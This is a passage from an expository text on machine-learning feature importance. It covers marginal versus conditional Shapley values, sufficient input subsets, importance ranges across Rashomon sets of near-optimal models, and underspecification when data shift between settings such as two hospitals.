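The model with w = 1 uses only X1, so it predicts 3 for a case with X1 = X2 = 3. In the marginal version, revealing X1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 3 and revealing X2 changes nothing, so the Shapley values are (3, 0). In the conditional version, revealing either feature also reveals the other, so whichever comes first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 3 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orderings, so the values are (1.5, 1.5).

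| Shapley values for (X1, X2) | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (6, −3) |
| Conditional | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The marginal values describe each model's formula, and the conditional values are the same for all models that make the same predictions on real cases.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about whether a feature that the model doesn't use should ever get credit. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it should not. Their first example is a yes-or-no version of the one above with w = 1, in which the conditional version credits the unused copy. They distinguish an object's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. However the properties affect one another, the entered numbers cause the output, and a user can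 change any of them without changing the rest. They conclude that to measure one number's effect on the output, the other inputs must keep their usual distribution, as they do in the marginal version.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make the same criticism in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* and add a practical one. They trained a lasso model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the features. The conditional version of Shapley values also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor who had required a lender to leave out a feature could wrongly conclude from such a score that the lender's model still used it.

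They also complain that the conditional distribution is hard to estimate in practice. The simplest estimate uses only the training cases that match the known values exactly. If each of a patient's measurements is unique, revealing any one of them leaves only that patient, so the first feature revealed gets all the credit and every feature ends up with the same score. Adding a little noise to the diabetes data would therefore make sex and body mass index look equally important. Analysts avoid this by smoothing the data or assuming a distribution, but the scores then depend on those choices too.

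Defenders of the conditional version object that the marginal version evaluates the model on impossible inputs, far from any real data. Aas, Jullum and Løland argue that this can give implausibly large values to highly correlated features, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods. In the Boston Housing regression, for example, Borgonovo and colleagues found an area with a predicted house value of 6.0 for which the property-tax feature had a Shapley value of 448. One of the predictions used to calculate that Shapley value was −1,000.

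Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general, because people use explanations for different purposes. They illustrate this with two cases.

In the first, a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans and ranked each applicant's features by both versions of the Shapley value. They then set the features to their means one at a time, in rank order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This was almost bound to happen. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is β(x − μ), its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and setting the feature to its mean removes exactly that contribution. The experiment confirms that the marginal version describes the model's formula,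 but not that a real applicant could change one feature without changing the others.

In the second case, a biologist wants to find genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso model and ranked the genes by both versions, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, sometimes one that doesn't affect the response, and the conditional version assigns some of the importance to the others. It doesn't identify which gene in the group affects the response, so the biologist gets a better list of candidates for further tests, but the genes on it aren't necessarily causes.

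The biologist could also change the model instead of the score. The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties, so it spreads weight over correlated features. Chen and colleagues found that marginal scores from an elastic net also spread credit across correlated genes.

Chen and colleagues also see a use for crediting unused features. They trained a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. The conditional version gave body mass index a clear share of the credit because it correlates with the features in the model. This score would mislead Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor, but an auditor who knows what it measures could use it to check whether a model relies on substitutes for a feature it is not allowed to use. Chen and colleagues note that a simple analysis of correlations could do so too.

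Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice between marginal and conditional scores "not a settled matter" and treats them as estimates of different quantities. His example is a model 2·x1 + x3 that ignores x2, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x1. All three features have variance 1, and he divides the variance of the predictions among them. The part due to x1 is 4, and knowing x2 alone explains 0.8² of it, or 2.56. In the conditional version, x2 gets credit for that 2.56 only when it is added before x1, which happens in half of all orders, so x2 scores 1.28 and x1 scores 2.72. The marginal scores are 0 for x2 and 4 for x1.

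The conditional score of 1.28 for x2 is better read as showing that x2 carries information about the model's predictions. Gnasso describes the conditional score as showing how the model uses its features, which is hard to accept here because the model doesn't contain x2.

His method also adds confidence intervals, which conditional scores had lacked, but the intervals are unreliable when features are nearly identical. At a correlation of 0.9, the 95% intervals for the two features contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time, and more data did not help. For correlations of about 0.9 or higher, he recommends scoring the whole group of features together or estimating the uncertainty differently. A group score also avoids having to divide credit between exact copies.

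Conditional Shapley values don't show which features the task requires either. In an example from *MinShap* (2026), X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the target, with independent noise of variance 1 at each step. Once X3 is known, the other two add nothing, so {X3} is the only Markov boundary. But if v(S) is the variance of the target that the features in S explain, the Shapley values of X1, X2 and X3 are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. X1 and X2 get 39% of the credit because Shapley values average over every order in which the features can be added, and these two can add information when they come before X3.

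The marginal approach may be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws every missing feature separately, which produces even more impossible inputs than the usual marginal version. But a clear explanation can still mislead a reader who thinks it describes the data.

### Several subsets can suffice for the same prediction

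The ambiguity described so far comes from having several models, but a single fixed model can also have several subsets of inputs that each lead to the same prediction.

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) calls these sufficient input subsets. Suppose a model makes a decision whenever its output reaches a threshold. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of features whose values keep the output at or above the threshold when the analyst masks all the others, for example by replacing them with their averages.

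When X1 = X2 = 3 and the threshold is 1, the model with w = 0.5 has two such subsets, {X1} and {X2}, because either feature alone gives an output of 1.5. The models with w = 1 and w = 2 have only {X1}. If the threshold is 2, the model with w = 0.5 needs both features. The subsets therefore depend on the model and the threshold, even though all three models predict 3 when both features are included.

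Trying every subset would take too long, so Carter and colleagues use a heuristic:

1. Mask the features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least.
2. Starting with all features masked, restore them in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored features form the first subset.
3. Set these features aside and repeat the search with the rest, until the remaining features can no longer reach the threshold.

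In one beer review, three separate groups of words were each enough for a neural network to predict a high aroma rating. The search that found these groups sets aside every feature it has used, so it can't find two subsets that overlap. The simplest search for Markov boundaries has the same limitation.

Carter and colleagues also trained a second type of network that was about as accurate. The subsets of words that were enough for one network were usually not enough for the other, so a reader can't assume that a subset found for one network will also be enough for another with the same accuracy.

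A later study of image classifiers, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), found an even larger gap between models. It used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. For each test image, the researchers kept the 5% of pixels that mattered most to one network and blanked out the rest.

| Who classified the remaining 5% of pixels | Accuracy |
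|---|---|
| The network that the pixels came from | 94.8% |
| The same type of network, trained again | 25.8% |
| Two other types of network | 29.2% and 27.5% |
| Four people, on 100 of the images | 19.2% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The first network was about as accurate on these pixels as on complete images, but retraining it from a different random start produced a network that could hardly classify images from them.

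New networks trained only on such 5% images were about as accurate as networks trained on complete images. Carter, Jain and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. That is probably partly right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the choice of pixels depended on the first network's classification of the complete image, so their positions alone may reveal the class.

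A second search algorithm found different subsets of pixels that also sufficed for the same networks, with more pixels near the edges. In one network, many of the pixels the first algorithm selected lay along the bottom border only because of how it broke ties.

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tried to count the sufficient regions. They divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. They report an average of about two regions per image when regions could not overlap, and between four and five when they could share one patch. However, their breakdown by image shows only one non-overlapping region for 79% of the images and several for about 18%, which is hard to reconcile with an average of two.

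*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a test in which users predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 86% when they saw a graph of several regions, each sufficient for the network's classification, while ordinary heatmaps, which show a single explanation, did not help.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) formally defines each of the three kinds of explanation in its title. In the two-copy model with w = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, each feature is sufficient, so neither is necessary. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) trains networks to output a small sufficient subset along with each prediction. This is faster than searching for one afterwards, but a reader who sees one subset doesn't learn whether there are others.

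*Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) looks for several regions of an image that could explain a network's prediction, by finding one region, excluding it and searching again. For a picture of a boat, the search first highlighted parts of the boat and later the water and sky. Across many images, the share of the highlighted area that lay on the labelled object fell from 0.68 for the first region to 0.30 for the third. This share measures agreement with a human outline of the object, so a low value may mean that the network relies on the background. It doesn't mean that the network ignores the region.

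The objection about impossible inputs applies to all of these methods, since a photograph with 95% of its pixels blank is nothing like the training data. A sufficient subset is enough for the model under a particular way of masking, but the model may rely on something else in complete images.

### From the model to the task

Importance scores are still meaningful when they differ between equally accurate models. The scores (2, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (8, 2) are each correct for a different function. Once the model, the data and the type of score are fixed, the score has one correct value, and an analyst can estimate it as precisely as they like by repeating the shuffling. Two types of score can also differ for the same model without contradicting each other. With w = 1, X2 has a marginal Shapley value of 0 because the model ignores X2, and a conditional Shapley value of 1.5 because X2 still carries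 information about the model's prediction.

Importance scores from one trained model are enough for some purposes. A bank that has to explain a refusal must describe the model that made the decision, even if another equally accurate model would have used other features. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know what happens if a sensor fails only needs to know about the model in use.

Importance scores describe a trained model, and conclusions drawn from them about the task may be wrong. The lasso gives X2 a score of 0 even though X2 helps to predict T. An analyst can often catch this mistake with little work by reordering the columns, changing the random seed or retraining without the top feature. If importance shifts to other features while accuracy stays the same, the scores depend on an arbitrary choice in training. These checks can show that a score is arbitrary, but they can't rule it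 out because they try only a few of the models that fit equally well. Ruling it out would require the range of scores over all near-optimal models.

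## Measuring importance across many near-optimal models

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest importance that a feature has across the models in a Rashomon set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* introduced it with permutation importance as the score. The analyst chooses a class of models and a tolerance, then searches among the models that predict within that tolerance for the one that relies on the feature least and the one that relies on it most.

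If even the highest value is low, an analyst can drop the feature with little loss in predictive performance, whichever good model they would have picked. Every good model in the class relies on the feature if even the lowest value is high. The range does not depend on column order, random seed or training algorithm, all of which can change a single model's scores. It therefore describes the prediction task, but only relative to the chosen class and tolerance.

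### The range for a near-copy

If X2 is an exact copy of X1, the range of X1's importance has no upper limit, because every model w·X1 + (1 − w)·X2 predicts equally well and the importance of X1 is 2w². A near-copy gives a finite range. Suppose X1 has variance 1 and X2 = X1 + d, where d is an independent error with variance 0.01. The target T is X1 plus noise. The model w·X1 + (1 − w)·X2 predicts X1 + (1 − w)d, so its expected squared error is 0.01(1 − w)² above the best achievable.

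A tolerance of 0.01 allows every w from 0 to 2. The permutation importance of X1 is still 2w², so it ranges from 0 to 8. The importance of X2 is 2(1 − w)², so it ranges from 0 to 2. In the best model, which has w = 1, the importance is 2 for X1 and 0 for X2.

If the noise in T also has variance 1, this tolerance is only 0.5% of the target's variance. Most analysts would consider that strict, yet the importance of X1 can range from zero to four times its value in the best model, because X2 is nearly a copy of X1. If X2 were unrelated to both X1 and T, the importance of X1 would stay between 1.8 and 2.2 in every linear model within the same tolerance.

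### How the range depends on the analyst's choices

The tolerance has a large effect on the range in the near-copy example:

| Tolerance in squared error | Allowed w | Importance of X1 | Importance of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.0025 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 2 |
| 0.04 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 18 | 0 to 8 |

At a tolerance of 0.0025, every allowed model uses X1, but at 0.01, one of them does not. Whether the range of X1's importance includes zero therefore depends on the tolerance, so a statement that it does is incomplete without the tolerance used.

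The range of importance also depends on which models the analyst allows. Allowing all linear models of X1 and X2, not just those whose coefficients add up to 1, barely changes the range at a tolerance of 0.01, raising its upper end from 8 to about 8.01. But if the analyst forbids negative coefficients, w can't exceed 1 and the importance of X1 runs only from 0 to 2. All the values above 2 come from models such as 2·X1 − X2, in which the two features partly cancel.

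The third choice is the importance measure. Fisher and colleagues also define the range for conditional permutation importance. In the near-copy example this score is about 0.02w, so at a tolerance of 0.01 it runs from 0 to 0.04 instead of 0 to 8. Both ranges cover the same models, but the conditional range is narrow because X1 contains little information that X2 lacks. A reader who saw only that range might conclude that X1 hardly matters.

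A range can also miss a feature's true importance if the model class is wrong. Fisher and colleagues simulated a target that had a curved relationship with two correlated features, then used only linear models. Their intervals were meant to contain each feature's importance in the true relationship at least 95% of the time. They did so when the curvature was moderate or less, but they were two to four times as wide as intervals from resampling a single fitted model. With stronger curvature, the intervals fell short of 95%, and larger samples generally made the shortfall worse. They still almost always contained the correct range for linear models, so most of the error came from using only linear models, which more data could not correct.

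Under a further assumption, the range can also provide information about a model that nobody outside the company can inspect. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues had the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the formula. They studied a flexible class of models that predicted the scores well, and found that race, sex and unmeasured substitutes for them were probably not the main factors. This holds for COMPAS only if at least one of these models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which no one can check without the formula.

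### Plotting the scores of all features together

Giving a separate range for each feature discards information about which scores occur in the same model. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep this information by treating each model as a point whose coordinates are the importance scores of all its features. The points for all models in the Rashomon set form the cloud, which they plot two features at a time. A downward slope means that models rely less on one feature when they rely more on the other, as they do with substitutes, while an upward slope means that the two features tend to be important together.

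In the near-copy example, the cloud is a curve. It starts at (0, 2) for w = 0, falls through (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 0) at w = 1, and rises through (4.5, 0.5) to (8, 2) at w = 2. The curve never touches (0, 0), so no good model can ignore both features. The two separate ranges don't show this because both include 0.

The curve's upward slope between w = 1 and w = 2 can be misleading. Both features' importance scores rise there, although either feature alone is enough to stay within the tolerance. The scores rise only because the coefficients grow in opposite directions.

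Dong and Rudin prove that the cloud for linear models with uncorrelated features is an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and that correlation tilts and bends it. They apply the method to data on reoffending, shopping coupons and image classification, and find that a feature's importance can differ greatly between models of nearly equal accuracy.

Plots of two features at a time can't show that good models need at least one of three or more substitutes. If X1, X2 and X3 are copies, some good model puts all its weight on X3, so the plot of X1 against X2 includes (0, 0). The same is true of the other two plots. The full cloud of importance scores still excludes the point where all three are zero.

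Variable importance clouds can also use other importance scores. In *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021) pool Shapley-based importance over the near-optimal models and demonstrate the method on criminal-justice data and electronic medical records.

### Adding resampled data

A Rashomon set computed from a small sample can change a great deal if the sample changes slightly. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with 124 simulated cases. They drew 500 bootstrap resamples and listed every good decision tree for each. The number of trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand per resample. In one resample, the importance of a feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good trees did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so all of the good trees seemed to rely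 on it.

Their remedy is to average over the resamples. For feature j and any value k, the Rashomon importance distribution is

RID_j(k) = average over resamples of (number of good models in which the importance of j is at most k) / (number of good models).

Each resample has the same weight, however many good models it produces. If one resample has ten good models, all with an importance of 0, and another has ten thousand, all with an importance above 0.3, then RID_j(0) is 0.5. The result is a distribution, from which an analyst can read an average, an interval or the probability that the importance is above zero. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this approach because it accounts for both the other good models and small changes in the data.

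Donnelly and colleagues compared their method with others on four simulated processes in which they knew which features affected the target. They gave each method the number of irrelevant features and checked whether it identified the right ones. Their method made no mistakes, but neither did four of the others, including ordinary random-forest importance averaged over resamples.

The second test distinguished the methods more clearly. Each method used a single training set to produce an interval for every feature's importance. Donnelly and colleagues then generated 500 new datasets and calculated the importance of each feature in the true process. Their intervals contained 95% of these values, while each competing method missed almost every value for at least one feature. In a third test, they built intervals from 50 independent datasets and measured how much these overlapped, on a scale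 from 0 to 1. For the noisy processes, their method had a median overlap of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and for importance clouds.

These results are good for stability, but they show little about substitutes. In the two simulations with continuous features, the features were all independent. The theory connecting the distribution to the true process also assumes that a set of models close to the truth in loss will be close to it in importance, which is false at any tolerance when some features are exact copies of others.

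Donnelly and colleagues also looked for genes that help predict how active HIV is in infected human cells. They used 14,614 cells from two donors, kept the 100 variables that predicted best individually, and listed the good sparse decision trees for each of 738 resamples. The gene LINC00486, which researchers had not previously linked to HIV, ranked first in importance. Its importance was above zero with a probability of 78.4%. The gene is often useful and a sensible candidate for laboratory work, but good models do not need it at the tolerance they used. In 96.2% of the resamples, the range of its importance across all good trees included zero, so at least some good trees gained nothing from it. Donnelly and colleagues therefore go too far when they regard the 78.4% probability as strong evidence that good models need the gene.

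### One tree, a hundred trees or ten thousand

Listing a complete Rashomon set often takes too much computation, so it is useful to know how many models are enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* tests this on 29 classification datasets. It ranks the features by their importance in the best tree, the best 100 trees and the best 10,000, then checks how well the smaller sets reproduce the ranking from the largest set. It repeats this for 20 resamples of each dataset.

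Their score adapted drop-and-retrain importance to lists of trees. They removed a feature, searched again for the best trees, and measured how much worse the whole list became. They compared two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

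| Compared with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, diabetes data | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Kendall's tau, bank data | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Datasets with a tau of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Datasets with a top-five score of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

The ranking from the best tree therefore matched the full ranking poorly in most datasets. On the bank data it was worse than a random order. The best 100 trees did much better, although their tau was only 0.21 on one dataset.

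The agreement about the most important features was better than these numbers suggest. On the bank data, the best 100 trees gave the same top five as the best 10,000 despite a tau of 0.64, so the disagreements concerned the lower ranks, where many features probably had almost equal scores. (The top-five score is supposed to be a Jaccard index, but that index cannot be 0.8 for two lists of five. All the values are multiples of 0.2, so they look more like the share of the five features that both lists contain.)

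Collecting the same number of trees also requires very different tolerances on different datasets. Each tree is scored by its error rate plus a penalty of 0.01 for each leaf, and lower scores are better. To collect 10,000 trees, the researchers had to accept scores up to 5% above the best on the tic-tac-toe data, 23% on the bank data and 39% on the thyroid disease data. The bank ranking from 10,000 trees therefore includes trees that many analysts would not call near-optimal. It is a reasonable reference for testing whether a shorter list of trees gives the same ranking as a longer one, but it isn't the correct ranking.

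### Features that nobody measured

These methods all consider only the features in the table, and a feature's importance depends on which other features are included. In a set of credit records, the share of a customer's accounts that carry a balance seems important when it is the only feature, but when the models can also use other features, the range of its importance across near-optimal models includes zero.

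In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) try to account for features missing from the data. They want the importance that an observed feature would have in the true relationship between the target and all relevant features, including an unobserved one, U. Their central idea is to fix U at one of its values, which makes the true relationship a function of the observed features alone, called a sub-model. If every sub-model predicts the observed data reasonably well, a Rashomon set with a large enough tolerance contains them all, and the range of the feature's importance scores across that set includes its score in each sub-model.

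For example, let X1, X2, X3 and U be independent coin flips. The target is X1 xor X2 when U = 0, and X1 xor X3 when U = 1. Without U, a model can be right at most 75% of the time. The two sub-models, "X1 xor X2" and "X1 xor X3", both achieve this. Drop-and-retrain importance is 0 for both X2 and X3, even though the process uses both, because a model retrained without one can use the other. Over all the models that reach 75%, the permutation importance of X2 ranges from 0 to 0.25. This range includes X2's importance in the true relationship, which is 0.25.

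The method, UNIVERSE, guarantees this kind of coverage under three main assumptions:

- The analyst knows an upper limit on the error of every sub-model on the observed data.
- The chosen class of models contains all the sub-models.
- The analyst knows how much a sub-model's importance scores can differ between the cases that have its value of U and those that do not. This difference is the drift, and the method widens the interval by the drift on both sides.

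The drift can be large. In the example, the model "X1 xor X2" is always right when U = 0, and shuffling X2 raises its error by 0.5. When U = 1, the model is right only half the time, and shuffling X2 does not change its error. The drift is therefore 0.5, and the interval for X2 widens from [0, 0.25] to [−0.5, 0.75]. It still contains the true value but is too wide to be useful.

To test the guarantee, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues split each of four real datasets in half, trained a separate tree on each half, and replaced the real labels with the trees' predictions. The unobserved feature was the half each case came from. With samples of 100 to 500,000 cases, the intervals contained the true importance in more than the promised 80% of trials, and leaving out any of the corrections could push coverage below the target. But the researchers gave the method the true error limit and drift, so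 although the tests confirm the mathematics, they don't show whether an analyst could choose these two numbers sensibly.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues also applied the method to the credit records. The strongest feature in those records is a risk score that banks often buy from an outside agency, and every near-optimal tree relies on it. The best tree is right 71% of the time. Even with no drift, the interval for the risk score's importance reaches zero once the assumed limit allows sub-models that are right 68% of the time. They conclude that other features could easily replace the score. But the calculation shows only that a replacement can't be ruled out under modest assumptions. It doesn't identify one, and one may not exist.

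A feature's importance in the true relationship is also not the same as its causal effect. Fisher and colleagues work out the connection between the two for a yes-or-no treatment. Permutation importance depends on the treatment's effects if the other features account for every reason treated and untreated cases would have differed anyway, and if every kind of case could have received either option. Even then, a treatment with an average effect of zero can have a high score if it helps some people and harms others.

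### Why selection frequency misleads

A common shortcut is to count how many good subsets contain each feature. Suppose the target is A + B plus noise, where A and B are independent signals with variance 1. One column records A, and ten identical columns, B1 to B10, record B. If a model may use only two features, the ten best pairs each consist of A and one copy of B. A appears in all ten pairs and each copy of B appears in only one, although A and B contribute equally to the target.

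| | A | Each copy of B | All ten copies as a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the best pairs that use it | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Permutation importance across the best pairs | 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Average permutation importance | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Rise in error if no model may use it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An average over good models has the same bias as a count. If the ten models have equal weight, the probability that a copy's importance is above zero is 10%, so an analyst who keeps the features that are usually important would drop all ten copies and lose the whole signal. The Rashomon importance distribution can have the same problem because it also averages over models. Resampling the cases doesn't help, since the copies remain identical in every resample.

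As in a confidence set of models, useless features distort the counts when subsets can be larger than necessary. If we add one useless feature to the table and let each model use three features, the best subsets are the 55 that contain A and any two of the other eleven features, because any such pair includes at least one copy of B. Each copy appears in 10 of the 55 subsets, and so does the useless feature, so the counts don't distinguish a perfect measurement of B from pure noise.

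A list of near-optimal decision trees can include trees with splits where both branches lead to the same prediction. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* allowed such trees in its main speed tests. An analyst who counts the trees that contain a feature would credit that feature even for splits that have no effect.

### Reporting indispensable features and groups of substitutes

In the B example, each of the ten copies has a range from 0 to 2. These ranges are all correct, and a good model can do without any single copy. But the separate ranges don't show that every good model uses one of the copies, so a reader could easily conclude that B is optional.

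An analyst can state the missing fact by finding groups of features such that every near-optimal subset contains at least one feature from each group. The minimal groups of this kind are called the minimal hitting sets of the near-optimal subsets. The ten best pairs have two, {A} and {B1, …, B10}. A feature that forms a group by itself is indispensable at the chosen tolerance, while the features in a larger group are substitutes, and every good model needs at least one of them.

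Such a search could go as follows:

1. Find the features that are indispensable at the chosen tolerance by forbidding each one in turn.
2. Collect near-optimal subsets, for example with the method of Liu and Lodi for sparse linear models, and list the minimal groups that all of them draw on.
3. Check each group by forbidding all its members at once. The loss should exceed the tolerance.
4. Allow the members back one at a time, with the rest still forbidden. Each should bring the loss back within the tolerance. If one does not, the group contains a feature that it doesn't need.

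For the ten copies, the last two steps take eleven solver runs. If the solver is exact, these runs prove that the group is correct for the training data, even if the list of subsets was incomplete. With an incomplete list, the analyst may still miss other groups.

Groups also describe substitutions that are not one for one. When X3 = X1 xor X2 and the target equals X3, the good subsets are {X3} and {X1, X2}, and the groups are {X1, X3} and {X2, X3}. Together, the groups mean that a model needs either X3 or both X1 and X2. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos's solution graph for equivalent subsets shows this as two branches, which is probably easier to read.

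For some tasks, a list of groups is too long to be useful. If an analyst may use five of the twenty noisy measurements, all 15,504 possible subsets tie, and the minimal groups are the 4,845 sets of sixteen measurements. It is shorter to write "any five of these twenty", which is a complete description.

The groups change with the tolerance, just as the ranges do. In the near-copy example, leaving out X1 raises the squared error by about 0.0099, so at a tolerance of 0.005, X1 is indispensable and X2 is unnecessary. At 0.01, the two form a group of substitutes. A useful report therefore states the model class, the quality measure and the tolerance in the same sentence as the finding, for instance: "Among linear models with two features, every model within 0.01 of the lowest squared error uses A and one of B1 to B10." An analyst who is unsure about the tolerance can repeat the search at two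 or three values to see which groups appear at all of them.

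## When equally accurate subsets stop being equivalent

The finding that a model needs A and one of B1 to B10 holds only for cases like those in the data. In another hospital, country or year, the ten copies of B may no longer agree, and a model that uses the wrong copy will fail.

Suppose two hospitals each examine 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have pneumonia. In both hospitals, 160 of the patients with pneumonia have low blood oxygen, as do 60 of the other 800. Doctors in the first hospital use a portable X-ray machine for 160 of the patients with pneumonia and 60 of the others, because these patients seem too ill to move. In that hospital, a model that predicts pneumonia from either low blood oxygen alone or use of the portable machine alone is right for 160 patients with pneumonia and 740 without, or 90% of all patients.

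The second hospital uses its portable machine whenever the X-ray room is busy, so 30% of patients get a portable X-ray whether or not they have pneumonia. The portable X-ray model is therefore right for 60 patients with pneumonia and 560 without, or 62% of all patients.

| Features in the model | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% | 90% |
| Portable X-ray | 90% | 62% |
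| Both | 92% | 83% |
| None (always predicts "no pneumonia") | 80% | 80% |

The third row assumes the two features are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. The best model then predicts pneumonia only when both are present. Adding the portable X-ray to blood oxygen raises accuracy by about two points in the first hospital and lowers it by seven in the second.

Data from more patients at the first hospital would not reveal the problem. Even subsets that are information equivalent at the first hospital may not be equivalent at the second. If doctors at the first hospital used the portable X-ray machine for every patient with low blood oxygen and no one else, the two columns would be identical there, and each would be a Markov boundary. The model that uses the portable X-ray column would still be right only 62% of the time at the second hospital.

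### The underspecification study of 2020

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this problem in real systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They trained several such models, confirmed that they did about equally well, and compared them on stress tests, which use data that differ from the training data in some relevant way.

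In one case, D'Amour and colleagues studied polygenic risk scores, which are usually linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. Many variants are nearly collinear, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour's team built 1,000 models of eye pressure, each with a different selection of variants, and trained them on data from mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. The models performed about equally well on British test data, though the one built by a standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than the rest.

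Performance varied far more on participants classed as "non-British", and the standard rule had no advantage there. The rank correlation between models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best model on British data did little to help find one that worked well for the other group.

In most of the other cases, the models had the same inputs and differed only in details of training, such as the random seed. Fifty image classifiers, for example, had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

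In a third case, like the portable X-ray one, fifteen models predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients with similar accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts across models, so the models had relied to varying degrees on when and how staff ordered tests. Some of the drop may have had a medical basis, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests also contain medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the timestamp was just as accurate on the original test data, so predictions on that data did not require the timestamp.

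D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between accuracy in training and good behaviour in use. Surgeons sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they consider cancerous, and the marks may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks. Avoiding the marks therefore makes a model less accurate on such images. When a procedure is merely underspecified, there is an equally accurate model without the unwanted feature, and the analyst only has to find a way to select it. The pneumonia example contains both problems, because the two single-feature models are equally accurate but the most accurate model in the first hospital uses the portable X-ray.

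### Later evidence on models that tie in testing

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, produced a tie between shape and hue with no test error. They trained networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the digit's size. The networks made no mistakes on held-out images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which can create combinations of shape and hue that never occur in training. Judged by shape, the networks were wrong on 26% of the edits, as often as a rule that reads only the hue.

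They also prove that more data of the same kind cannot remove such errors. If two rules agree on everything that occurs in the data but disagree on 26% of possible edits, any rule a learner returns must disagree with at least one of them on at least 13% of the edits. Nothing in the data shows which of the two rules is right.

Equally good models can also stop being equivalent in systems that make a sequence of decisions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) compared five policies that behaved identically when they had five jobs to complete. With six to ten jobs, they behaved differently and had different success rates. It was still possible to succeed every time if the system could take any action that at least one of the five policies would have taken. But the researchers established this by analysing the new task, which may not be possible in advance.

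A model's confidence may give little warning that its accuracy has fallen. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on new subtypes of familiar classes. On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points, while confidence fell by no more than 16.

Small changes in the distribution are less of a threat. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that a model within ε/2 of the best on one distribution stays within ε of the best on another if the distributions' Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much they differ, is at most ε²/8. For ε = 0.1, a tolerance of ten percentage points, the limit is 0.00125. The divergence between the two hospitals for the X-ray feature and the diagnosis is about 0.23, more than 180 times the limit. The theorem therefore gives some reassurance about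 next month's patients in the same hospital if procedures stay the same, but not about a hospital with different procedures.

### Causes, effects and other members of the boundary

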